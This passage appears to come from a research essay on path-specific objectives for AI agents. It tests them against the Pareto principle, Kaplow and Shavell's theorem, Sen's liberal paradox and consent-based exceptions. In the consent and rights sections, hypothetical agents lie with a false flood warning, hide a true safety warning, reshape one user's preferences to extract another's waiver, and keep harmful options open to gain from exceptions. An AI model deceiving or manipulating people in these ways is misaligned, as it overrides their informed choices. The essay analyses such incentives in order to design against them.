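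With a zero weight, maximising the weighted sum can pick a dominated policy when there is a tie. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to the owner and 2 to the person, and another is worth 10 to the owner and 0 to the person. With all the weight on the owner, both policies maximise the sum, although the first dominates the second. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the test for an AI agent that acts for two people. Its version allows zero weights in both directions, so it needs an exception for ties like this one.

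Requiring strictly positive weights can also exclude too much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) notes that some efficient points maximise no sum with such weights. For example, if the achievable pairs of utilities fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then $(1, 0)$ is efficient because no other point gives the first person as much. But any positive weight on the second person favours a point a little further round the edge. Che and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the set has flat sides and corners. Mixing a finite number of policies for a finite number of stakeholders always produces such a set, so in that case a policy is efficient if and only if it maximises a sum with strictly positive weights.

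In the ice-cream example with $w = -2$, if the owner has weight $k_1$ and the person has weight $k_2$, the long way scores $k_1$ and barging through the short way scores $10k_1 - 2k_2$. The long way therefore scores higher if the person's weight is more than 4.5 times the owner's. The second return that Farquhar and colleagues compute, which subtracts 11 for barging, is the same weighted sum with $w = -11$ and equal weights. With $w = 2$, the long way scores lower for all positive weights. In the war game, honesty gives the highest weighted sum whenever the target has at least as much weight as the signaller.

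The test for Pareto dominance compares actual utilities. A path-specific agent maximises a quantity calculated as if the delicate state had its default value, and this quantity need not match any weighted sum of actual utilities. The action that maximises it is therefore not necessarily Pareto-efficient.

Stakeholders may also disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that divides a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Suppose the robot promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this plan, because Alice would need at least two thirds of the weight to get a red cake, and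 at most one third for Bob to get a green one. The test still works if we apply it to whole policies in advance, using each person's own expectations.

Those expectations can change whether $b$ dominates $a$. A manager who is convinced that $a$ never changes anyone's preference expects a reward of 5 from it and prefers it to $b$, so $a$ is no longer dominated when judged by stakeholders' own beliefs. The path-specific score is the reward that someone would expect if they believed the agent had no influence on the delicate state.

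### When the choice is efficient

The simplest guarantee applies when no available action changes $Z$. Then $g$ is zero for every action, and the agent maximises actual reward. The same is true if reward doesn't depend on $Z$, either directly or through later events. If some stakeholder values exactly that reward, and one policy is uniquely best for it, the agent picks that policy. Every alternative is worse for that stakeholder, so none can dominate it. Similarly, *Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that stable and optimal models coincide if the data don't respond to the model.

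The optimum has to be unique because an agent can break a tie in favour of a dominated action. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 5, but one also upsets the user in a way that doesn't affect reward. The upsetting action is dominated, and the agent may pick it. If it gave a reward of 5.01, the agent would certainly pick it, and the choice would be efficient because switching to the other action would reduce the owner's reward by 0.01.

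Keeping the distribution of $Z$ across users the same isn't enough either. Suppose half of all users live in the country and like posts about farming, and the other half live in cities and don't. An agent plans to show farming posts to the country users, but its campaign makes them stop liking those posts and makes the city users start. Half of all users still like farming posts, so the campaign satisfies a no-change constraint. But the score counts clicks from the country users that the agent won't get.

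Some influence is harmless for this purpose. The difference in actual reward between the chosen action $a$ and any alternative $b$ is

$$\underbrace{\big(\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(b)\big)}_{\text{lead}} + g(a) - g(b)$$

So $a$ still has the highest actual reward if its lead over each alternative $b$ is greater than $g(b) - g(a)$. In the example where $a$ changes the preference with probability $c$, the lead is 1, $g(a)$ is $-5c$ and $g(b)$ is 0. The condition is therefore $5c < 1$, or $c < 0.2$, the same threshold as before.

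These guarantees all cover cases in which an ordinary reward maximiser would have made the same choice. Designers adopt a path-specific objective because they expect the two to choose differently, and when the two differ, the choice must be efficient for another reason. One possible reason is that the chosen action leaves the delicate state unchanged. Suppose it does so for every user, and the stakeholders include people with every value of $\lambda \ge 0$, where a shift now means any departure from the default. An alternative that nobody objected to would also have to leave every user's state unchanged, because people with a large enough $\lambda$ would otherwise reject it. Both actions' scores would then equal their actual rewards. Since the agent chose the action with the highest score, the alternative can't offer more reward, so the agent's choice is on the frontier.

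The long way round in the ice-cream example meets this condition if the person's position is what stakeholders care about. Action $a$ doesn't meet it, because it changes the user. The local news feed doesn't either. It also shifted the user's taste, but it was efficient because the user liked it best of the three.

An objective can also include efficiency from the start. Carroll and colleagues propose keeping only the policies that every possible version of the user likes at least as much as inaction, then choosing one that no other policy in this set dominates. Any policy that dominated the chosen one would also be at least as good as inaction for every version of the user, so it would be in the set too. The chosen policy is therefore undominated among all policies, at least when the versions of the user are the only stakeholders. In the clickbait example, this objective selects news. However,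 the versions of the user may agree on so little that only inaction is left.

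## Must any evaluation that looks at causal paths violate the Pareto principle?

In the examples so far, path-specific objectives led to dominated choices in some cases and efficient ones in others. A theorem in welfare economics suggests that no such objective can avoid conflict with the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that an evaluation which gives weight to anything besides people's utilities must rank some state of the world above one that everyone prefers to it. Their targets were legal and moral principles, such as making the punishment fit the crime. But the causal path by which people get a benefit is also something besides their utilities, so the theorem bears on path-specific objectives.

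### The proof

Let a state $x$ be a complete description of the world, including how it came about, and let an evaluation $F$ give it the score $F(x)$. The evaluation is *welfarist* if the score depends only on people's utilities. Suppose $F$ is not welfarist. Kaplow and Shavell take it that there must then be two states, $x$ and $x'$, which give every person the same utility but have different scores, say $F(x) > F(x')$.

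Now add a little of some good that everyone values to $x'$, and call the result $x''$. Everyone prefers $x''$ to $x$. But if $F$ is *continuous* in that good, a small enough addition changes the score by as little as we like, so

$$F(x'') < F(x) \quad \text{although} \quad u_i(x'') > u_i(x) \text{ for every person } i$$

This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires an evaluation to rank one state above another whenever everyone prefers it.

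Suppose each person's utility is the sum of what they get through a permitted path and what they get through a forbidden one, and that a path-specific objective includes only the permitted part.

| State | By the permitted path | By the forbidden path | Each person's utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $x'$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $x''$ | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The objective ranks $x$ above $x''$, although everyone is better off in $x''$. The addition need not be small, since this ranking holds until the addition reaches 5, when everyone would have 10. If the addition came through the forbidden path, the score would stay at 0 however much people gained.

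Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, illustrate the proof with the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. One legal regime follows the principle. Another fines wrongdoers more heavily and supports victims through social insurance, so that everyone is as well off as under the first. If the second regime also saves a penny per person in administrative costs, everyone prefers it, but anyone who thinks compensation by the wrongdoer is worth more than that saving will still rank it lower.

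They also have an argument that doesn't need continuity. If everyone is in the same position, a policy with higher total well-being is better for each person, so a principle that rejects it makes everyone worse off. The same applies to a recommender whose users are all alike and whose reward is exactly their utility. Whenever a path-specific objective leads it to give up some of that reward, its choice is strongly dominated from the users' point of view.

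### A bad pair may never be on the menu

The theorem guarantees that a pair like $x$ and $x''$ is conceivable, but not that the agent will ever have to choose between them. The path-specific recommender's choice of local news, for example, was undominated among its three feeds. Its score would conflict with everyone's preferences if some hypothetical feed were added, but that feed isn't one of its options.

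Even an agent with many options may avoid the conflict. Suppose it can add 1 by the permitted path, whatever else it does. It can then turn $x'$ into $x''$, but it can also improve $x$ too, which gives everyone 6 and scores 6. The agent chooses this improved $x$, which $x''$ does not dominate. The conflict arises only if the extra benefit is unavailable without the forbidden path, for example because manipulating people saves time that the agent can spend on helping them.

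The theorem about causal fairness, by contrast, shows that for almost every distribution of applicants, the same college could actually adopt the better rule. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem covers far more kinds of evaluation but doesn't show how often conflicts arise. Chang, a legal scholar who disputes their conclusions, quotes them as calling the rarity of real conflicts "simply irrelevant", because they want to know which criteria are acceptable in principle. But how often conflicts arise matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent.

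### Prohibitions and tie-breakers

An absolute prohibition on manipulation might seem to escape the theorem, since it makes the evaluation jump at the line between manipulating and not manipulating. It does not escape. Suppose everyone has the same utility $u \ge 0$, and let

$$F = \frac{u}{1+u} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if nobody was manipulated} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A state without manipulation scores at least 1, and a state with manipulation scores less than 1. If people have 5 each without manipulation, the score is about 1.83, which is higher than the score when they have a million each with manipulation. Yet $F$ rises smoothly with $u$ both among states with manipulation and among states without it, so it is continuous in the sense that the proof requires. An absolute prohibition therefore conflicts more severely with the Pareto principle than the path-specific score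 does, under which a large enough addition by the permitted path would be acceptable.

As Kaplow and Shavell point out, only a jump in the opposite direction would avoid violating the Pareto principle. The smallest benefit to everyone, even a billionth of a cent, would have to outweigh any amount of unfairness wherever unfairness affected the ranking. A prohibition on manipulation that lapses when manipulation would give everyone a gain of at least 3 has a jump at 3, but it still blocks manipulation that would give everyone a gain of 1.

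One rule with the right kind of jump ranks states by total utility and uses the path only to break exact ties. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, notes that this rule isn't welfarist but does satisfy the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell say they wouldn't take seriously a notion of fairness that mattered only for ties. A designer worried about manipulation would also have little use for the rule. If total utility were measured in clicks, the recommender would choose politics with 21 clicks over local news with 14, regardless of the path.

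### Giving unanimity priority

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000), which responds to an early version of the theorem, offers a more useful proposal. It gives everyone a right to the option that is best by some standard of fairness, and lets them waive that right together if they all prefer something else. The procedure starts with the fairest available option and chooses it unless there is another that everyone prefers. If there is, the procedure keeps only the options that everyone prefers to the first, takes the fairest of those, and repeats the check.

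With the path-specific score as the standard of fairness, this procedure avoids the Pareto violation in the ice-cream example. Pushing the person into the river earns the owner 10 instead of 1 and is worth $w$ to the person. If $w = 2$, both prefer the push, so the agent pushes. If $w = -2$, the person objects and the agent goes round. The path still matters a great deal when people's interests conflict, whereas it hardly matters under the tie-breaking rule.

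The agent's behaviour does depend on tiny differences in $w$. It pushes the person at $w = 0.01$ and goes round at $w = -0.01$. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a change of pennies should alter the whole basis of an assessment. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because only one of them involves somebody losing so that somebody else can gain. That is a reasonable moral distinction, but an agent that has to guess $w$ could easily get its sign wrong.

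Chang's procedure also lets a third option reverse the ranking of two others. Kaplow and Shavell describe a society in which Bill is very well off and everyone else is close to starvation. Regime B would help the others enormously but cost Bill a cent by violating a trivial right. Regime C would violate no rights, but it would help the others less than B and cost Bill much more.

If the only choice is between the present regime and B, Bill can insist on the right and block the change. If C is also possible, concern for overall welfare favours C over the present regime, and everybody, including Bill, prefers B to C. So B is chosen, but only because C was available. Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd. Chang answers that a reasonable standard of fairness would never have entitled Bill to a regime in which others starve, and that the availability of C matters because it determines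 what Bill can expect if he refuses to waive the right. An agent built this way could change its behaviour when a new option appeared, even if it never chose that option.

Giving unanimity priority also assumes that unanimous preferences always deserve it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) disputes this, arguing that people can agree on an option for conflicting reasons. Suppose a left-wing user wants a political feed because they expect it to move the country left, and a right-wing user wants it because they expect the reverse. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement is a weak reason to lift a restriction on influencing people.

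### One set of weights or several

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as Kaplow and Shavell's article, accept that the theorem is valid but argue that it establishes less than welfarism in the usual sense. The theorem only requires that, within a single society, states with equal utilities rank equally. Welfarism as social choice theorists define it also requires utilities to be combined in the same way in every society. Ruling out different formulas for different societies takes further assumptions.

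A design can therefore take causal paths into account without violating the Pareto principle. Suppose an agent maximises a weighted sum of the owner's and the bystander's utilities. The designer gives the bystander five times the owner's weight in any problem where the agent could gain by using the bystander as a means, and equal weight in every other problem. With $w = -2$, the long way scores 1 and the short way scores $10 - 5 \times 2 = 0$, so the agent takes the long way. In another problem with the same utilities, where the bystander's loss is only a side effect, the short way scores $10 - 2 = 8$ and the agent takes it. The causal path changes the choice, but the agent maximises a sum with positive weights in each problem, so its choice is on the Pareto frontier. The weights must be the same for all options within a problem, because otherwise the choice may be Pareto-dominated.

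In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept the comment's mathematics but consider it irrelevant, because the principles they criticise distinguish between states with equal utilities inside one society. For example, someone who believes that the punishment must fit the crime prefers a regime where it always fits to one where it never does, even if everyone is equally well off in both. A path-specific objective is open to the same criticism, since it scores $x$ at 5 and $x'$ at 0 within a single problem. The comment therefore doesn't answer this criticism of the objective as Farquhar and colleagues define it, although a designer could replace that objective with weights that vary between problems.

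*A note on welfarist versus non-welfarist social welfare function* (An, 2023) disputes the proof's opening step even for one society. It constructs a model in which a non-welfarist evaluation has the same form as a welfarist one, and concludes that non-welfarist evaluations can obey the Pareto principle. This could happen with causal paths if the forbidden path always supplied exactly a fifth of everyone's utility. A score that left the path out would then be 0.8 times utility, so it would rank all states just as utility does, and no pair like $x$ and $x'$ would exist. But designers adopt path-specific objectives because some actions rely on the forbidden path much more than others.

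### People who mind the path

All of this assumes that people don't care how they came by a benefit. Many people dislike being manipulated, even when they end up with something they value. Let $p$ be what a person gets by the permitted path and $f$ what they get by the forbidden one, and suppose they mind each unit of $f$ by an amount $c$. Then

$$u = p + (1-c)f \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = p$$

If $c = 0.6$, state $x''$ is worth only $1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 3$ to each person. Everyone then prefers $x$, so $x''$ does not Pareto-dominate it. But the theorem still applies. If we add 4 to $x'$ instead of 1, everyone gets $4 + 2 = 6$, which is better than the 5 they get in $x$, while the score is only 4. Such a pair exists for every value of $c$ below 1.

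At $c = 1$, utility equals the score, so they don't conflict. Above 1, the conflict reverses because the objective doesn't penalise manipulation. With $c = 2$, a state with $p = 6$ and $f = 10$ is worth $-4$ to everyone but scores 6, so the objective ranks it above $x$.

A click that a recommender gets by changing someone's taste may do that person little good, even if they don't dislike the influence. In that case, leaving the click out makes the score a better estimate of welfare. Kaplow and Shavell don't object to using principles this way, as proxies for well-being. They also accept that people can have a taste for fairness, and they count satisfying it as part of utility.

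That concession matters for the Pareto test because if even one person has $c = 1$, that person ranks every pair of states in the example as the objective does, so no lower-scoring state can be better for everyone. Chang argues more generally that a single person who always prefers the fair outcome is enough to prevent any conflict, and expects that in the real world someone will almost certainly object on moral grounds to any given departure from fairness. The stakeholders with unlimited $\lambda$ in the recommender examples have a similar effect, since one of them will reject any increase in the chance of a shift.

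But this would protect any objective. A recommender that always shows the longest post is never strongly dominated if the stakeholders include someone who cares only about the length of posts. Kornhauser (2003), in *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, uses the term "strategy of incorporation" for treating every concern that motivates a person, including their views about justice, as part of their preferences, and argues that this creates difficulties for welfarists themselves. Chang also warns that if Kaplow and Shavell define welfarism so broadly that it includes Chang's own procedure, their theorem amounts to the claim that the Pareto principle implies itself.

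An onlooker who never uses the recommender but objects to the manipulation of those who do is a harder case. Kaplow and Shavell observe that excluding all preferences about other people would also exclude love for one's children. Chang would count the onlooker's objection if the users' feelings about one another also count, but would not give the onlooker a veto. The objection would only stop the Pareto principle from requiring the change, and users who want the feed might still be entitled to it.

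Counting a dislike of manipulation is legitimate if there is evidence for it besides the objective's own ranking. A designer could describe $x$ and $x'$ to the people affected and ask how much more they would need to receive by the permitted path in $x'$ before they preferred it to $x$. Someone who needs 3 has $c = 0.6$, because the addition has to make up for $0.6 \times 5$. Someone who would switch for any addition, however small, doesn't mind the path. If everyone affected gives that answer, a designer who still appeals to their dislike of manipulation is replacing their preferences with the designer's own.

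## Do rights conflict with Pareto efficiency, and does consent resolve it?

Kaplow and Shavell see a conflict with the Pareto principle as a reason to give up notions of fairness. Thirty years earlier, the economist Amartya Sen found a similar conflict between the principle and individual rights. Chang reports that Sen instead came to reject the Pareto principle "as a universal rule". Sen's conflict is harder to dismiss as hypothetical, because it arises among three options that are all available.

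Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of choosing for a group can meet three conditions at once:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method produces a choice however people rank the options.
- *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, the method never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.
- *Minimal liberty*: at least two people are each *decisive* over some pair of options. Whichever of the two a decisive person prefers, the method never chooses the other one while the preferred one is available.

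Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, derive the contradiction from Sen's own example, in which a prude and a lewd reader could each read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader's first choice is for the prude to be made to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

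Each reader is decisive over whether he reads the book himself or nobody does. Under the prude's right, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and under the lewd reader's right, the lewd reader reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd reader reading it, so the prude reading it ranks above the lewd reader reading it. Every option therefore ranks below another, and the method can't choose any of them.

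The contradiction arises even when the two rights have no option in common. Suppose one person is decisive over $x$ and $y$ and ranks the options $w, x, y, z$ from best to worst, while another is decisive over $z$ and $w$ and ranks them $y, z, w, x$. The rights put $x$ above $y$ and $z$ above $w$, and both people prefer $w$ to $x$ and $y$ to $z$, so again each option has another above it.

### An assistant with one place on its course

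Suppose an AI assistant has time to coach only one person into a habit of daily meditation. It can coach Anna, Ben or nobody. Anna thinks meditation is a waste of time, but would rather waste her own time than see Ben waste his. Ben thinks meditation is good for people and would like to take it up, but he believes Anna needs it more.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
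| Anna | Nobody | Anna | Ben |
| Ben | Anna | Ben | Nobody |

If each person has the say over their own habits, Anna rules out coaching Anna, because she would rather the assistant coached nobody. Ben rules out coaching nobody, because he would rather be coached himself. Respecting their rights therefore leaves only coaching Ben, which is strongly Pareto dominated because both of them would rather the assistant coached Anna.

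A no-change constraint with "coach nobody" as the default would give a different answer. Coaching nobody is Pareto efficient because it is Anna's first choice, but it denies Ben a say over his own habits.

Making the rights weaker doesn't help much. Salles and Zhang consider a right that allows ties and only prevents the group from ranking the option a person likes less above the one they prefer. The group could then treat Anna and nobody as tied, and nobody and Ben as tied, while still ranking Anna above Ben. This avoids a cycle but is still inconsistent, because two options that both tie with a third should tie with each other. An agent that gives each option a numerical score can't rank this way. The weaker rights require the score for Ben to be at least as high as the score for nobody, and the score for nobody to be at least as high as the score for Anna, while the Pareto principle requires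 Anna to score higher than Ben.

### Discounting some preferences

Some replies to Sen attribute the conflict to the preferences involved. If Anna and Ben each cared mainly about their own habits, they would not agree that the assistant should coach Anna, and the problem would disappear. But a designer can't choose what users care about. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that it can't easily be avoided there either by assuming that people lack the troublesome preferences.

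Sen's 1976 solution leaves people's preferences unchanged but does not count all of them. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reconstructs it by first combining what each person wants within their own sphere into a single order. Here, Ben over nobody and nobody over Anna give the order Ben, nobody, Anna. A *liberal* asks the group to count only those of their own preferences that agree with such an order.

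Suppose Ben is a liberal. He still thinks Anna needs the coaching more than he does, but he doesn't want that opinion to decide what happens to her. The Pareto principle applies only when everybody's preference counts, so it no longer applies here, and the assistant coaches Ben. Suzumura proves that this method always works if there is at least one liberal and the rights do not contradict one another.

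If neither Anna nor Ben volunteers, however, the assistant has to decide for them which preferences to ignore. Chang defends ignoring malicious ones, such as a prejudiced majority's dislike of a minority's mere presence. Anna and Ben are meddling but not malicious, and Ben may be right about who would benefit more. Discounting his opinion protects Anna's say over her habits but leads to an outcome that both of them like less than the alternative.

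### Rights that people can waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle but allowed rights to be waived. He appeals to a tradition in which a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees ...". His rule treats a person's right as waived if using it could lead, given other people's rights and the preferences everyone shares, to a result no better for that person than the one the right let them avoid.

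If Anna uses her right to rule out her own coaching in favour of coaching nobody, Ben will use his right to take the place. Anna likes this less than being coached herself, so the rule treats her right as waived. Ben keeps his right because using it could only lead to a further switch to coaching Anna, which he likes even better. His right rules out coaching nobody, and the Pareto principle rules out coaching Ben. The assistant therefore coaches Anna, and neither of them would prefer that it coach Ben.

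Gibbard proved that this kind of right is always compatible with the Pareto principle, but the result depends on exactly when a right is waived. His rule also waives a right when using it could leave the person exactly as well off as before. Jerry Kelly thought this waived rights too readily and proposed waiving a right only if its owner could end up worse off. Suzumura showed that Kelly's change makes the rights contradict one another, even without the Pareto principle.

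Suppose one friend wants their shirts to match, the other wants them to differ, and each finds the two colour combinations they don't want equally bad. If either changes shirts to get what they want, they can expect the other to change in response, which leaves the first friend with an outcome as bad as the original one. Both therefore keep their rights under Kelly's rule, and for every combination of colours, one of them has the right to rule it out.

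A waiver also has to bind. Suppose the assistant has room for two people after all, and Anna and Ben rank the four possibilities like this:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nobody | Only Anna | Only Ben | Both |
| Ben | Both | Only Anna | Only Ben | Nobody |

They could agree that the assistant will coach only Anna. But once it has started, Anna would prefer it to stop, and Ben would prefer it to coach him as well. The agreement lasts only if the assistant holds them to it, which means continuing to coach Anna after she wants to quit.

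Harel and Nitzan suggest that people trade rights instead. Anna would decide whether the single place goes to Ben or is left empty, and Ben would decide whether it goes to Anna or is left empty. Anna would rather leave it empty than give it to Ben, and Ben would rather give it to Anna than leave it empty, so the assistant coaches Anna without contradiction. Suzumura objects that letting one person run another's private life according to their own tastes is paternalism, which few liberals would accept as a defence of liberty. Some such trades also create contradictions between rights that were previously consistent.

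### Rights as fixed features and permitted moves

Robert Nozick objects to Sen's treating a right as a say in what the group chooses. He argues that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the group can then choose only among the options that remain. If Nozick decides to live in Massachusetts, options in which he lives in New York are not "appropriate objects to be entered in a social ordering".

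On Nozick's account, Anna declines the single place, Ben accepts it, and there is nothing left to choose. The assistant never rejects a unanimously preferred option, because coaching Anna is no longer an option. But coaching her was feasible, and both would have preferred it. Nozick's account makes rights a limit on the Pareto principle but doesn't prevent the dominated outcome.

In a 1992 paper reprinted in Suzumura's collection, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura develop a similar idea using games. A *game form* specifies the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of each combination of moves. A right is a person's freedom to make any permitted move, together with other people's obligation not to make forbidden ones.

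They illustrate the difference from Sen with a conformist and a nonconformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants the shirts to match and the nonconformist wants them to differ, so in each of the four combinations one of them would rather have worn their other shirt. If each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, every outcome violates somebody's right. But both chose their shirts freely, and it's odd to say that someone's right to choose was violated because they guessed wrong about what the other would wear.

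The game removes that contradiction between rights, but not Sen's conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose there are two places, and Anna and Ben can each accept or decline coaching. Anna does better by declining, whether or not Ben accepts, because she would rather nobody were coached than only her, and only Ben than both of them. Ben does better by accepting, whatever Anna does. The assistant therefore coaches only Ben, although both would prefer that it coach only Anna. Gaertner and colleagues write that the conflict "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

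Letting people choose the rules doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. Suzumura imagines two people who may either pick their own religions or have society pick one for both. One cares only about outcomes and would like them to have different religions, while the other values the freedom to choose above any outcome, so both prefer the rules that let each person choose. Each is also free to read a certain book or not, and under those rules their choices about the book leave both worse off than another feasible outcome would. Similarly, even if everyone affected by an AI agent approved its constraints in advance, the agent could still choose something they all like less than a feasible alternative.

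### Which reply does a path-specific constraint resemble?

A no-change constraint is closest to Nozick's reply because it fixes one feature of the world, the delicate state, and lets the agent choose among the remaining options. A path-specific objective does something similar, but only when calculating the score.

The important difference is who fixes the feature. Nozick decides where he lives, but under a path-specific constraint the designer chooses the default, and the person whose habits or position is at stake may have no say. If Anna and Ben both came to want coaching and ranked the option of coaching nobody last, an agent under a no-change constraint would still coach nobody, and that outcome would be strongly dominated.

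In the language of games, a no-change constraint gives people a *passive right*, which restricts others regardless of what its holder wants. Gaertner and colleagues give the example of a man who has a right not to be persecuted for being a Hindu but would like the government to execute him so that he can become a martyr. The government would violate his right by executing him, even though he wants it to. There are good reasons to protect someone's life this way, but they are much weaker for protecting a person's position on a path when that person would be glad to move.

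### When the permitted option hurts more

A rule against using people can also hurt the person it protects. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people. You could throw a bystander in front of it, which would save the five but paralyse the bystander. Many people think this is wrong, but would allow you to turn the trolley onto a track where it kills the bystander as a side effect of saving the five. If you can do either, a rule that permits only the turn leads to a Pareto-dominated choice, because throwing the bystander saves the same five people and is better for the bystander.

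The philosopher Frances Kamm's *principle of secondary permissibility* makes an exception for such cases. As Pummer quotes it, we may do something normally forbidden "as a substitute for what we may permissibly do and could do", if this is in the best interests of the person we harm. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine (2015)* describes how defenders of the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means more strictly than harm as a side effect, can use the principle to avoid awkward verdicts. As its title indicates, the paper argues that this defence fails.

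A path-specific objective has the same awkward feature, because it neither rewards influence as a means nor penalises influence as a side effect. Suppose the agent in the ice-cream example can reach the long route only by opening a sluice, which soaks the person on the short route.

| Plan | Score | Actual reward | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sluice, take the long way | 1 | 1 | −5 |
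| Push the person aside, take the short way | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent opens the sluice. Pushing would be better by 9 for the agent's owner and by 3 for the person, so the agent's choice is strongly dominated. If soaking the person is permissible, Kamm's principle would allow the push instead. The principle requires only that the push be better for the person than what the agent would otherwise do, so it doesn't require their consent.

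*Against substitutive harm* rejects the principle, arguing that its victims can be worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. In the third row of the table, for example, the agent is also permitted to stay put, in which case the person loses nothing. The push looks like a favour only because the agent was going to open the sluice. The principle is easier to defend if every permitted alternative is worse for the person than the push.

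Building the exception into an agent would also give it a reason to keep harmful alternatives available. The agent is permitted to push the person and collect 10 only if the sluice route is open, and otherwise it gets nothing. It would therefore gain from ensuring that some permitted option always hurt the person more than pushing would.

### When consent lifts the ban

Consent seems a better basis for an exception, since the person can say whether they mind. But if consent lifts the ban, the agent can also gain by getting the person to consent.

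Go back to the original ice-cream example, in which the short way earns 10 and the long way earns 1 and harms nobody. Suppose the objective now credits the short way if the person agrees to move, and ignore any delay from asking. The agent can make a plain request, lie that the path is about to flood, or add a true warning that the bank where the person would have to stand is slippery. With invented rates of agreement, the scores are:

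| What the agent says | Share who agree | Score using the actual answer | Score using the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (default) | 30% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Plain request and false flood warning | 90% | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Plain request and true warning about the bank | 15% | 2.35 | 3.7 |

If the person's actual answer counts, the agent lies, because lying raises its score from 3.7 to 9.1. Even if the designer prevented lies, the agent would keep quiet about the slippery bank. It has an instrumental control incentive over the person's consent.

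The designer can apply the earlier remedy here too, using the answer the person would have given under the default action, a plain request. No path then leads from the agent's words to the answer the designer uses, so all three messages score 3.7. The agent no longer has an incentive to lie, but, as with other ties, it has no particular reason to be honest either.

However, the default answer can differ from what the person wants now. Someone who would have agreed to a plain request may refuse after hearing about the slippery bank. Their default answer is still yes, so the agent may push them aside while they are saying no. At the rates in the table, the agent would override 15 people in every hundred this way if everyone who agrees after the true warning would also have agreed without it.

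The opposite mistake is less alarming but leads to dominated choices. Suppose someone would have refused a plain request, but is happy to move after learning that the ice cream is for a sick child. The agent relies on the default answer, which is still no, so it goes the long way even though both the person and the owner prefer the short way. Relying on the default answer excludes the effect of true information as well as lies, because both influence the person's decision through the same causal path.

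Requiring both answers to be yes prevents the agent from overriding a refusal. It also makes it useless to lie to anyone who would have refused the plain request. But the agent would again have a reason to hide the slippery bank from those who would have said yes, because it would want to keep their agreement.

A designer could remove that reason as well by separating the score from the permission. When the agent decides what to say, it scores its options as if the person will give the default answer. When it decides whether to move them, it needs both a default yes and an actual yes. The agent then gains nothing from hiding the bank and never overrides a refusal. But it sometimes expects more reward than it gets, since a frank warning scores 3.7 but delivers 2.35, and it still takes the long way when someone has changed a default no to an informed yes.

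That last problem shrinks if the default request tells the person everything relevant, including the state of the bank and whom the ice cream is for. The default answer is then informed, and the agent can learn it by making the request instead of predicting the reply. The designer has to decide what is relevant, and the person must still be able to change their mind afterwards. Even when the request is honest, the answer proves little if the agent has already changed the preferences it is based on.

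Inferring consent from people's preferences, as Gibbard's rule does, is open to another kind of manipulation. Anna waives her right only because Ben wants to be coached. If Ben at first preferred that the assistant coach nobody rather than him, Anna could safely use her right, and the assistant would coach nobody. But an assistant that earned more by coaching Anna could make Ben want to be coached. Anna would then waive her right, and the assistant would have obtained her consent without speaking to her. Using default values only for Anna's preferences would not prevent this, because the assistant changed Ben's.

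### Efficiency with some rights held fixed

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) instead proposes changing the definition of efficiency. It divides rights that matter to people's autonomy into those with a price, those that someone has assigned, and those that institutions protect. An outcome is *autonomy-Pareto efficient* if no feasible alternative Pareto dominates it while keeping the same institutions and the same assigned and protected rights.

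If the person on the path has a protected right not to be moved, barging past them is not one of the alternatives. Taking the long way is then efficient by this definition, even on the hot day when the person would have enjoyed a swim. If Anna and Ben each have a protected right to decide about their own habits, coaching Ben is also efficient, because coaching Anna would mean overruling her.

This is a coherent way to describe what an agent can achieve without violating people's rights. But like any comparison limited to permitted options, it can't show whether the rights justify ruling out the other options. *Post-AGI Economies* itself notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be dominated under another.

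Rights with a price work differently because people can trade them, and the comparison includes those trades. If the person would move for any payment above 3, the owner could pay them 4 and take the short way. The owner would keep 6 instead of 1 and the person would be better off too, so the long way is no longer efficient. Moving a right from the protected group to the priced one therefore makes it waivable.

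It also brings back the incentive to manipulate. An agent that could persuade the person to accept 1 would save its owner 3. If the agent can do this for free, the paper's theorem on market efficiency no longer applies.

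## Whose preferences count when the agent can change them?

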